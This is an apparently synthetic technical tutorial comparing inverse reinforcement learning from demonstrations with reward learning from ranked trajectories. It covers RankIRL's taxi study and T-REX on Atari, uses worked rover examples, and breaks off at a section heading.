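# Learning rewards from ranked trajectories instead of expert demonstrations

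## Demonstrations, rankings and the rewards inferred from them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Somebody has to supply the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each situation, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and distance from pedestrians, and they admitted that although they could drive, they could not confidently assign weights to these factors. Reward learning tries to avoid this difficulty by inferring the reward from what people do or prefer.

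Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, and it usually assumes that the demonstrator acted optimally or nearly so. The alternative is to start from a ranking, in which someone orders several recorded attempts from worse to better. None of the attempts needs to be good. A person who cannot fly a drone can often see which of two flights went better, so rankings are easy to collect, but they don't show how much better one attempt was than another. The question is whether rankings of attempts of differing skill provide useful information about the reward, and whether the resulting rewards are as accurate and stable as those IRL infers from demonstrations.

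### A rover in a yard

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

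As an example, a small solar-powered rover drives around a yard of square cells. The cells are the states, and the four compass moves are the actions. The wheels sometimes slip and the rover lands in the wrong cell, so the model needs probabilities. The true reward is 2 for entering a sunny cell, −1 for entering a muddy cell and 0 for entering any other cell. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Each run of a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states the rover passes through. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. The three trajectories below have six moves each, and their returns are undiscounted to keep the arithmetic simple.

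| Trajectory | Sunny cells | Muddy cells | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sun and mud are the features of this task, and the weights on them are (2, −1). Feature expectations are the average discounted amount of each feature that a policy accumulates:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

where φ(s) lists the features of state s. A policy that produces A half the time and B the other half has feature expectations (2, 1). Its expected return is 2×2 − 1×1 = 3, which is the average of 4 and 2. Whenever the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return equals w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights happen to be. Abbeel and Ng built their algorithm on that identity.

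### From demonstrations to a policy, with or without a reward

Behavioural cloning, the most direct use of demonstrations, learns no reward. It treats each recorded state and action as a training example and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. The crudest version, which Abbeel and Ng used as a baseline, copies the expert's action in any state the expert has visited and moves at random everywhere else. A neural network generalises better, but a small mistake still takes it into states the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, and the errors compound. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) gives this as the reason cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids compounding errors by scoring whole trajectories instead of single decisions.

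Abbeel and Ng's method first averages the expert's feature totals over the demonstrations and picks an arbitrary policy to start from. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Find the weights, within a vector of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin.
2. Run reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
3. Compute that policy's feature expectations and add it to the list.

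The cycle stops when the margin falls below a tolerance ε. At that point some mixture of the policies on the list, which picks one of them at random before each run, has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. By the identity above, its true return is also within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations suffice for this with probability 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. The number of states does not enter the bound at all.

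The guarantee covers only the policy, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true weights. A mixture that matches the expert's feature totals earns the same reward as the expert and no more, so the learner performs poorly when the demonstrator does. This limit is the main reason for wanting another kind of data.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that many different mixtures match the same feature totals and that nothing in the earlier method chooses between them. Their rule is to take the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has a simple form:

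$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

Here R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ under the current weights, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over all trajectories. If A, B and C were the only routes across the yard, the true weights would give them probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Each learning step adds to the weights the demonstrated feature totals minus the totals the model predicts. Suppose the weights start at their true values and the demonstrator only shows route A. The model predicts an average of about 2.69 sunny cells and 1.73 muddy ones, while A has 3 and 2. The first step therefore raises the weight on sun and, by nearly as much, the weight on mud. The weights would stay the same if the demonstrator also took B and C as often as the model predicts. The method is sound when people's errors fit the model's assumptions, but it can produce odd weights otherwise.

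Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for simply choosing the fastest road. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as predicting nearly 80% of paths correctly. This overstates the result, because the predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance on only 53% of the withheld trips. Demonstration-based IRL has since been applied on a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 route model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips, which improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

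The original maximum entropy method needs known transition probabilities and has to solve the MDP again at every step. Adversarial methods need neither. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced, trains a policy π against a discriminator D, a network that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the expert. In Rawat and Rust's notation the two play the game

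$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, sets out the training loop. The learner runs its current policy, the discriminator takes a gradient step on the new samples and the expert's, and the policy then takes a small step towards behaviour that the discriminator cannot tell from the expert's. Ho and Ermon derived the method from IRL itself. They showed that inferring a reward with no restriction on its form, and then optimising it, yields a policy that visits every state and action exactly as often as the expert does. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is the special case where the reward must be linear.

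GAIL has a drawback for anyone who wants the reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that it is unsuitable as one. Their own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), keeps the game but fixes the shape of the discriminator:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

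Here s′ is the next state. After training, g is the learned reward, and h accounts for the part of the score that reflects how good it is to be in a state rather than the reward received there. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust note that the separation is only approximate outside those conditions.

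### Why behaviour never settles the reward

If the rover's reward is zero everywhere, every trajectory earns zero, so every trajectory is optimal, including the one the demonstrator showed. The all-zero reward is consistent with any behaviour, and Ziebart and colleagues name it as the standard degenerate answer.

More plausible alternatives also fit the demonstration. If A, B and C are the only routes and the demonstrator chose A as the best, the true weights (2, −1) are consistent with that choice, but so are (1, 0), under which mud does not matter, and (1, 1), under which mud is as good as sunshine.

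Another, subtler change, called reward shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Without discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate terms cancel, and the additions along a trajectory sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal policy, and that no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve it when the transitions are unknown. Demonstrations from an optimal agent in one environment are therefore not enough to distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

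Shaping is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. But a reward learned for states and actions may depend on where each action used to lead, and if the action now leads somewhere else, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged "ant" loses the use of two legs at test time. The ant trained with GAIL fails completely, while a new policy trained on AIRL's reward learns to crawl.

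In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) still introduce IRL as an ill-posed problem and list learning from pairwise comparisons as one alternative to IRL.

### What a ranking adds

Suppose a judge ranks the rover's three trajectories A over B over C. B and C contain the same amount of sun, but C has one more muddy cell, so preferring B means that mud has a negative weight. Preferring A to B means that two extra sunny cells outweigh two extra muddy ones, so the sun weight is positive and larger in magnitude than the mud weight. These rankings rule out the weights (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The most informative comparison for mud was between the two worst trajectories, which a demonstrator trying to do well would never have recorded. The remaining weights form a region called the feasible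 reward set, which includes both (2, −1) and (1, −0.1).

Judges make mistakes, so in practice a method attaches a probability to each preference. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired choices from 1952:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

B and C have returns of 2 and 1, so the model gives B a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 of winning the comparison. A and C have returns of 4 and 1, so A wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.95. Equal returns give each trajectory a probability of 0.5. The formula is the maximum entropy distribution with the sum Z taken over only two trajectories, which makes it far easier to compute. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that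 rankings turn reward learning into a binary classification problem that needs no access to the MDP.

Fitting the reward means choosing its parameters to make the recorded preferences probable. The usual loss for each pair is −log P, which is 0.31 for a correctly ordered B and C and 0.05 for a correctly ordered A and C. The all-zero reward has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so any reward that orders at least one pair correctly and none incorrectly has a lower total loss. Brown and colleagues, whose T-REX method applies this loss to ranked demonstrations, distinguish a reward that justifies the demonstrations from one that explains their ranking.

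Rankings still leave some ambiguity about the reward. The formula uses only the difference between the two trajectories' returns, so adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes nothing when the trajectories have equal length. Potential-based shaping also leaves the comparison unchanged, at least without discounting, if the trajectories have the same start state and the same end state.

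Comparisons also can't separate the scale of the reward from the reliability of the judge. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by multiplying returns by a rationality parameter β. At β = 0 the judge chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity each comparison becomes a strict inequality. Doubling β has the same effect on the data as doubling every reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the Bradley–Terry form but warns that it could lead to poor inferences if the judge has biases it doesn't model.

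### Preferences before 2018

Learning from ranked trajectories predates deep learning versions of the idea. Brown and colleagues trace it to the preference-based policy learning that Akrour and colleagues proposed in 2011 and the preference-based IRL of Sugiyama and colleagues in 2012. Both optimise a policy from preference rankings over demonstrations. In 2016, Burchfiel and colleagues and El Asri and colleagues used trajectories with numerical scores. Scores show how much better one trajectory is than another, which a ranking omits, but they require a judge who can assign them. According to Brown and colleagues, the preference-based methods considered only rewards linear in hand-made features and did not study extrapolation, the ability to judge trajectories that are better than any in the data, and none of this work reached tasks as large as video games. Syed and Schapire proved in 2008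 that a learner can be guaranteed to outperform its demonstrator if it is told in advance which features help and which hurt. In the rover example, the ranking provided this information, since B over C shows that mud hurts, and A over B then shows that sun helps.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied comparisons to Atari games and simulated robots, collecting them while the agent was still learning. People watched two clips side by side and chose one. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that the clips lasted one to two seconds, and that the system trained an ensemble of models and asked about the pairs on which their predictions of the human's choice disagreed most. Feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment, and about an hour of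 human time was enough to train some novel behaviours. Brown and colleagues still considered the method burdensome, since the Atari work needed thousands of labels and a person available throughout training. Ranking a fixed set of trajectories beforehand removes the need for that supervision, but also the chance to ask about strange behaviour the learner discovers later.

### Measuring accuracy and stability

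"Accuracy" has three meanings in this literature, and a reward can do well on one and badly on another. The simplest measure is the share of trajectory pairs not used in fitting that the learned reward orders correctly; guessing gets 50%. Another is the correlation between predicted and true returns over a set of trajectories, which is rightly unaffected by scale and offset because rankings do not determine them. The most demanding is the true return of a policy trained on the learned reward.

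The rover's ranking allows the weights (1, −0.1), which order A, B and C correctly and predict returns of 2.8, 1 and 0.9, with a correlation of 0.96 to the true returns. But relative to sun, they penalize mud only a fifth as much as the true reward does. Suppose a second yard has two routes, one through three sunny and three muddy cells and the other through two sunny cells and no mud. The learned reward predicts 2.7 for the first and 2 for the second, so a policy trained on it takes the muddy route and gets a true return of 3 when 4 was available. Three trajectories are a weak test, but larger sets have the same weakness if they all come from the same range of skill or the same part of the environment.

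The trained policy's return depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm as well as the learned reward, and a policy that copies the expert well can score highly even if the method has learned no usable reward. Fu and colleagues, for example, found that AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well on ordinary imitation tasks. Measuring either the policy's return or the correlation with true returns also requires a known true reward, which simulators provide. Testing on held-out pairs requires only a judge's rankings, but the score then measures agreement with the judge, including the judge's mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues had neither a true reward nor rankings for the taxi drivers they studied, so they could only check whether their model predicted the drivers' choices.

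One kind of stability is stability across seeds, which is how little the result varies with the random numbers or the starting point of training. Maximum entropy IRL with linear rewards and deterministic transitions and fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss are both convex problems, so they have no false optima. When the reward is a neural network, neither is guaranteed to be convex, and Brown and colleagues call the adversarial IRL methods notoriously difficult to train.

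Stability under label errors is how accurate the learned reward remains when some of the rankings are wrong. (The counterpart for demonstrations is suboptimal behavior, which maximum entropy methods tolerate if it is limited and occasional.) The kind of error matters as much as the amount. If a judge wrongly ranks C above A, that label affects the weights about twenty times as strongly as a correct label for the same pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about one in 21 comparisons of A with C is reversed, and about one in four comparisons of B with C, so errors in those proportions don't systematically distort the reward. The model's assumption fails if a judge makes errors as often on obvious pairs as on close ones, or is consistently biased in one direction.

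A reward is stable across environments if it still leads to good behaviour after the transitions or the layout change. The disabled ant and the rover's second yard both test this. A policy copied from an expert is of little use in such a test, because its actions no longer have the same effects. A learned reward can in principle be optimised again from scratch, provided it captured the goal of the task and left out details specific to the environment where it was learned.

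## Drivers and grid-world agents sorted by skill

Taxi fleets log the movements of all their drivers, good and bad, which provides plenty of recorded behaviour without asking experts for demonstrations. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, proposed RankIRL to learn a reward from such records. It sorts demonstrators into a few ranks of skill and looks for a reward under which the members of each rank score higher than the members of the rank below. RankIRL ranks people rather than single trajectories, so it represents each driver by one vector of feature expectations, averaged over all of that driver's recorded driving.

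Castro wrote the paper in 2011, and the NIPS conference rejected it. He posted it almost unchanged in 2019, after Daniel Brown, a student at the University of Texas, asked how to cite one of its propositions. In a preface, Castro warned that he would not submit it for review in that form and that he no longer had the code or the GPS data. Nobody can rerun the experiments, so the proposition and the fitting method deserve more weight than the results.

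### What the expert's choice hides

Proposition 1 concerns an expert who acts perfectly. It states that there is a task with a true reward R\*, an approximate reward R̂ and two non-expert policies such that:

- the expert's policy is the best one under both rewards;
- one non-expert earns far less than the other under R\*;
- the two non-experts earn exactly the same under R̂.

The proof needs only one decision with three actions. Suppose the rover stands at a fork, with a charging pad worth 1 straight ahead, gravel worth 0 to the left, and a ditch worth −100 to the right. (These numbers are invented; the proof uses an arbitrary constant.) The expert drives to the pad. A second reward, with 1 for the pad and 0 for both the gravel and the ditch, still makes the pad the best choice. But under this reward, a policy that stops on the gravel and a policy that drives into the ditch both earn 0,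 while under the true reward they are 100 apart, which proves the proposition. More demonstrations from the same expert would not help, because they would all end on the pad.

The mistake does no harm while the pad stays reachable. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, restate the proposition and point out that the mistake causes trouble when the environment changes. If the track ahead collapses, driving straight on also leads into the ditch, and all three actions earn 0 under the approximate reward. A rover that chooses among them at random lands in the ditch two times out of three, for an average return of about −67, when turning left would have given it 0.

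Ranking the three outcomes, pad over gravel over ditch, breaks the tie. Brown and colleagues add to the proposition that a reward that respects the ranking must give the gravel a higher return than the ditch, so the rover turns left. However, the ranking reduces the original statement's "far less" to "less". In this example, RankIRL's fitting rule, set out below, gives the pad 0.71, the gravel 0 and the ditch −0.71, however bad the ditch really is. If the rover is offered a shortcut that reaches the pad nine times in ten and otherwise ends in the ditch, the shortcut's expected return under the learned reward is 0.57, compared with 0 for the gravel. The rover therefore takes the shortcut, whose true expected return is −9.1.

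The proposition is also narrower than it may look. It shows that a misleading reward is consistent with the expert's behaviour, and a particular IRL method might still return a better one. In this example Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the expert after a single cycle, so its arbitrary starting policy settles the weights:

| Starting policy | Pad | Gravel | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives into the ditch | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
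| Stops on the gravel | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0.82 | −0.41 | −0.41 |

Only the start in the ditch gives the correct order. The start on the gravel makes gravel look worse than the ditch.

An imperfect expert would reveal more. A demonstrator who follows the maximum entropy model, with returns of 1, 0 and −100, picks the pad 73% of the time, the gravel 27% of the time and the ditch practically never. Choosing gravel more often than the ditch is evidence that gravel is better, so the problem is worst when the demonstrator never errs. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a one-step example with three actions as a counterexample to ranking-based rewards.

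### From ranks to weights

RankIRL fits its reward by ordinal regression, which predicts labels that have an order but no fixed distances between them, such as film ratings. Castro and his co-authors took their version from Shashua and Levin, in *Ranking with Large Margin Principle*, a paper from 2002. Number the ranks from 1 for the worst to k for the best, and let μᵢ be the feature expectations of demonstrator i. RankIRL solves

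$$\min_{w,a,b,\varepsilon,\varsigma}\; \sum_{r=1}^{k-1}(a_r-b_r) \;+\; C\sum_r\sum_i\left(\varepsilon_i^r+\varsigma_i^{r+1}\right)$$

subject to

$$w\cdot\mu_i \le a_r+\varepsilon_i^r \;\text{ for } i \text{ in rank } r, \qquad w\cdot\mu_i \ge b_r-\varsigma_i^{r+1} \;\text{ for } i \text{ in rank } r+1,$$

$$a_r \le b_r \le a_{r+1}, \qquad \|w\|\le 1, \qquad \varepsilon,\varsigma \ge 0.$$

A demonstrator's score is w·μᵢ, the return that the weights w predict.

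- **Margins.** The number aᵣ is a ceiling on the scores in rank r, and bᵣ is a floor under the scores in the rank above. The margin between the two ranks is bᵣ − aᵣ. Minimising the sum of aᵣ − bᵣ makes the total of the margins as large as possible.
- **Slack.** The variables ε and ς measure how far a demonstrator's score rises above its ceiling or falls below its floor. Each unit of slack costs C, which Castro and colleagues set to 1 in every experiment.
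- **Norm.** Without a limit on the length of w, doubling the weights would double every margin. Shashua and Levin require a length of at most 1 instead of exactly 1, because that keeps the problem convex and the best solution has length 1 anyway.

Nothing in the program refers to transitions, so RankIRL, unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, finds its weights without solving an MDP.

A small case is easy to solve by hand. Three demonstrators drive the rover around the yard, one in each rank, and their average counts of sunny and muddy cells are (0, 2) for the worst, (2, 3) for the middle one and (3, 0) for the best. Leave slack out for now. Each ceiling and floor then sits exactly at a demonstrator's score, and the total of the margins is

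$$w\cdot(\mu_2-\mu_1)+w\cdot(\mu_3-\mu_2)=w\cdot(\mu_3-\mu_1).$$

The middle demonstrator cancels out of the total, which is largest when w points in the direction of μ₃ − μ₁ = (3, −2). Dividing this vector by its length, √13, gives weights of about (0.83, −0.55). These weights put the scores in the right order, with margins of 1.11 and 2.50, so they are the solution.

The middle rank therefore acts only as a constraint, and any middle demonstrator whose score falls between the other two would leave the weights unchanged. Suppose the middle one visited 3 sunny and 7 muddy cells instead. With the yard's true weights of 2 for sun and −1 for mud, the three returns are −2, −1 and 6, so the ranking is still correct. But the weights (0.83, −0.55) would score the middle demonstrator at −1.39, below the worst one at −1.11. Without slack, the program must change the weights to (0.86, −0.51), which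 give the two the same score. The constraint aᵣ ≤ bᵣ allows a margin of zero, so maximising the total can leave two ranks with no gap between them.

With slack at C = 1, even that constraint has no effect in this example. Raising a ceiling by one unit reduces the margin by as much as it reduces the slack, so the program returns (0.83, −0.55) again and ranks the middle demonstrator below the worst. C = 1 is the lowest value that Shashua and Levin allow for three ranks of one demonstrator each.

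They also describe an alternative, the fixed-margin strategy, which maximises the smallest gap between neighbouring ranks. For the original three demonstrators, it gives weights of (0.97, −0.24) and makes both margins 1.70.

| Demonstrator | Sunny, muddy | True return | Sum-of-margins score | Fixed-margin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0, 2 | −2 | −1.11 | −0.49 |
| Middle | 2, 3 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.21 |
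| Best | 3, 0 | 6 | 2.50 | 2.91 |

Both rewards fit the ranking perfectly but give mud different values. If a sunny cell is worth 1, the true value of a muddy cell is −½, while the sum-of-margins weights make it −⅔ and the fixed-margin weights make it −¼. The ranking is consistent with any value between −2 and +⅓, so it does not establish that mud is bad. RankIRL picks one reward from that range by a geometric rule. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) instead studies the whole set of rewards compatible with experts of differing skill.

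### Even and odd rows

To test the method, Castro and colleagues built a 16×16 grid in which even rows were clearly better places to be than odd rows, although the optimal policy gave no sign of it. Each cell had its own feature, so the learned weights could be read directly as a reward map with 256 entries. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm received the optimal policy's feature expectations. RankIRL received those too, together with three worse policies:

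- one that avoided odd rows and went right along even rows, then moved down once in the last column;
- one that did the same with odd and even rows exchanged;
- one that avoided even rows and followed odd rows to the left.

RankIRL's reward favoured the even rows, and the policy trained on it avoided the odd ones. The policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did not distinguish between them. Measured against the return of the true optimal policy, RankIRL did better by at least 20%, even as the number of sampled trajectories varied. Its rewards also varied much less from run to run, because Abbeel and Ng's method started from a random policy each time. Castro and his co-authors report similar results against maximum margin planning, another method that imitates experts.

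This experiment demonstrates the proposition fairly but is a weak test of the method, because whoever designed the worse policies knew which rows were good. The policies ranked below the expert differ in exactly the part of the reward that the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal, whereas real novices may differ in ways that have little to do with it. The evidence is also limited, since the paper gives neither a table of returns nor the spread across runs, and Castro admits in the preface that the colours of the grid plots, including the learned reward maps, make no sense.

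### Thirty taxis in Hangzhou

The taxi data came from 5,000 drivers in Hangzhou over a year. About once a minute, a GPS unit logged each taxi's position, its speed and whether it was carrying a passenger. The aim was to learn where an empty taxi should go to find its next fare. Castro and colleagues used the weekdays of a single month and ranked drivers by the share of the day they spent vacant. They then chose ten expert, ten mid-level and ten low-ranked drivers.

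The road network had 2,203 segments. Each segment counted as two states, one for each direction, which gave 4,406 states with one weight each. The team's computers could not solve a program of that size in 2011, so the team divided the city into areas with at most 130 features each, fitted each area separately and combined the results.

Because of that division, the limit on the length of w applies separately in every area, so an area where good and bad drivers behave almost alike gets weights as large as an area where they differ sharply. The paper does not report whether the weights were rescaled before they were combined, so those for the airport and the city centre may not be comparable. The ranking also describes a driver's whole day, while each area's program is meant to put the drivers in the same order within that area. The division may not have been necessary, because Shashua and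 Levin give an equivalent form of the program in which the number of unknowns depends on the number of demonstrators, not the number of features. For thirty taxis in three equal ranks, it has 40 unknowns.

The team used the combined weights to compute the value of each road, meaning the discounted reward a taxi could expect to collect from there onwards. The airport had a high value even though the best drivers did not spend much time there. Bus stations and hospitals also had high values, while mountain roads had low ones. The paper attributes the city centre's fairly low value to traffic and cites an earlier finding that the most successful drivers do not always search where demand is highest.

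All of this is plausible, but there was no true reward to compare it with, and it is easy to find reasons for a map after seeing it. Fitting the ranking would also prove little, because thirty drivers give only thirty feature vectors and an area has up to 130 weights. If the vectors are linearly independent, which is possible in any area with at least thirty states, some set of weights reproduces any ranking of those drivers, even a random one. The data also included nearly 5,000 drivers left out of the fit. A better test would have been to use the learned reward to rank them by skill and compare that ranking with their actual vacancy. Castro and his co-authors report no such test.

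Later data support ranking drivers by vacancy. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Slower searching yields higher efficiency*, analysed 2.3 billion GPS points from nearly 40,000 drivers in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu. They measured efficiency as the share of driving time with a passenger, which is nearly the reverse of RankIRL's vacancy measure. In their example days, an efficient driver reached 0.71 and carried 39 passengers, while an inefficient one reached 0.48 and carried 23. Efficient drivers tended to stay efficient from day to day, and efficiency rose with income. The length of trips with passengers hardly differed between the groups, so the gap came from the search for passengers.

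The same study casts doubt on RankIRL's features. Li and colleagues divided Beijing into one-kilometre squares and compared where the best and worst quarters of drivers picked up passengers. The two groups shared 82% of the squares that either group used (a Jaccard index of 0.82). Both found most of their passengers in the city centre, but the efficient drivers drove more slowly while searching and turned more often. The difference in turning remained when the comparison covered only the busiest 5% of pick-up sites.

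RankIRL's features record the road a taxi is on and its direction, but not its speed. If the skill of Hangzhou's drivers was of the same kind, a reward based only on location could not express most of it, and the fit would reflect incidental differences in where the thirty drivers went. The comparison is imperfect because the cities are different and a one-kilometre square is much coarser than a road segment. *Hunting or waiting?*, a 2011 analysis of 5,350 taxis that Zhang co-wrote, had described drivers by time, location and strategy together. Castro and his co-authors regretted ignoring the time of day.

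### The same weights every time

The paper claims that RankIRL is "inherently unambiguous" because the same feature expectations always produce the same weights. This is nearly right mathematically. Suppose two different weight vectors of length 1 were both optimal. Because the problem is convex, the vector halfway between them would be at least as good, and it would be shorter than 1. Stretching it to length 1 would improve the result, so the original two could not have been optimal. The argument requires only that the margins add up to more than the slack penalty. In the example with one driver per rank, this condition would fail if the best and worst demonstrators had identical feature expectations, and every direction would then be equally good.

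This removes the dependence on a starting policy found in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which is an advantage, but it does not make the weights correct. A method that always returned (1, 0) would be just as repeatable. The sum-of-margins and fixed-margin rules each give a unique answer for the three rover drivers, and the two answers differ.

It also does not protect against a different sample of behaviour. If another week of records put the worst rover driver at (0, 1) instead of (0, 2), the weights would move from (0.83, −0.55) to (0.95, −0.32), halving the penalty for mud relative to the reward for sun. The two outer demonstrators alone determine the weights in that example, so an error in either one directly changes the reward. Ten drivers per rank should reduce the effect of such errors, but the paper does not refit the taxi reward with other drivers or another month. Its closest test is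 in the grid world, where RankIRL kept its advantage when the number of trajectories changed. That result is for the trained policy's return and does not show how much the weights moved.

Demonstrators may also be ranked wrongly, and Castro and colleagues suggest using the slack variables to find these errors. One method starts with a few demonstrators and adds another only if it has zero slack. The other fits all the demonstrators, then removes or re-ranks the one with the most slack. They tried removal on a related problem, learning good routes through the city from taxi drivers, where they had struggled to find a sensible ranking. They report that removal greatly improved the output but give no figures.

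Slack measures disagreement with the fitted reward, which may itself be wrong. For example, three rover drivers with averages of (0, 2), (3, 7) and (3, 0), listed from worst to best, are all ranked correctly. At C = 1, however, the program scores the middle driver below the worst and gives the worst driver a slack of 0.28. Removing the worst driver leaves two who visited the same number of sunny cells, and the new weights are (0, −1), which give sunny cells no value. In the taxi problem, which has more weights than drivers, the program may instead be able to fit a wrongly ranked driver without any slack.

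## Ranked play in Atari games and simulated locomotion

The taxi drivers' true reward was unknown, but Atari games have a score that can be used to check a learned reward. In 2019 Brown and colleagues used these scores to test T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). They hid the score from the learner, gave it twelve recordings of poor play ranked by quality, and compared the reward it inferred with the score. Unlike RankIRL, T-REX learns from rankings of single recordings, and it represents the reward with a neural network that takes raw images, so nobody has to choose features by hand.

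### From a ranking to a policy

For the Atari games, the procedure had four steps.

1. Rank the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true score with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved its policy at intervals while it was still weak. Twelve saved policies played one full game each, and the true scores gave the ranking.
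2. Cut the games into snippets. Pick two games at random and take a run of 50 to 100 observations from each, of equal length. The snippet from the higher-ranked game gets the label "better". Most games used 6,000 such pairs.
3. Train the reward network. It takes four consecutive frames, with the score and the number of lives blanked out, and outputs one number. Add up the outputs over each snippet, and adjust the network to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss on the labels.
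4. Freeze the network and train a new policy on its output, again with PPO, for 50 million frames.

Unlike GAIL's discriminator, T-REX's reward stays fixed while the policy trains, which makes the last step an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

Before passing the learned reward to PPO, Brown and colleagues put it through a sigmoid function, which limits it to the range from 0 to 1, to avoid problems of scale. This also makes every reward positive, which matters for the results because each extra step of play then adds to the total. For example, two steps with a learned reward of 1 each total 2, and ten steps with −1 each total −10. After the sigmoid, the totals are 1.46 and 2.69, so the longer, worse stretch has the higher total.

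### How a snippet gets the wrong label

The ranking compares whole games, but the network trains on snippets, and a snippet from the better game may be the worse of the two. Take the rover's trajectories A and C, with returns of 4 and 1, and suppose their rewards move by move are:

- A: 2, −1, 2, −1, 0, 2
- C: 0, −1, 0, 0, 2, 0

A contains four three-move snippets, with returns of 3, 0, 1 and 1. C's four snippets have returns of −1, −1, 2 and 2. T-REX would label A's snippet as better in all 16 pairings, but it is worse in six of them, so 38% of the snippet labels are wrong even though the ranking is entirely correct.

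Brown and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring the snippet from the better game to start no earlier than the snippet from the worse game. In the example, this leaves ten pairings, three of which are mislabelled. They found that the restriction improved performance, probably in part because it encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses.

Because this restriction means the later snippet always comes from the better game, a reward that measured only elapsed time would never contradict a label. In the rover example, a reward equal to the move number gets six pairings right and ties on the four that start together, while the true reward gets three wrong. Ties are rare in a long game, so elapsed time could fit the training pairs better than the real score does. The network isn't given the elapsed time, but the screen often shows how far a game has progressed, for example by the number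 of bricks left in Breakout. Held-out snippets drawn under the same restriction would not reveal the mistake, so testing for it requires whole games, preferably by other players.

In Enduro, a racing game, training on snippets produced a policy that scored no points. For this game, Brown and colleagues instead trained on 2,000 pairs of nearly complete games, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

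### Twelve games hold at most 29 bits

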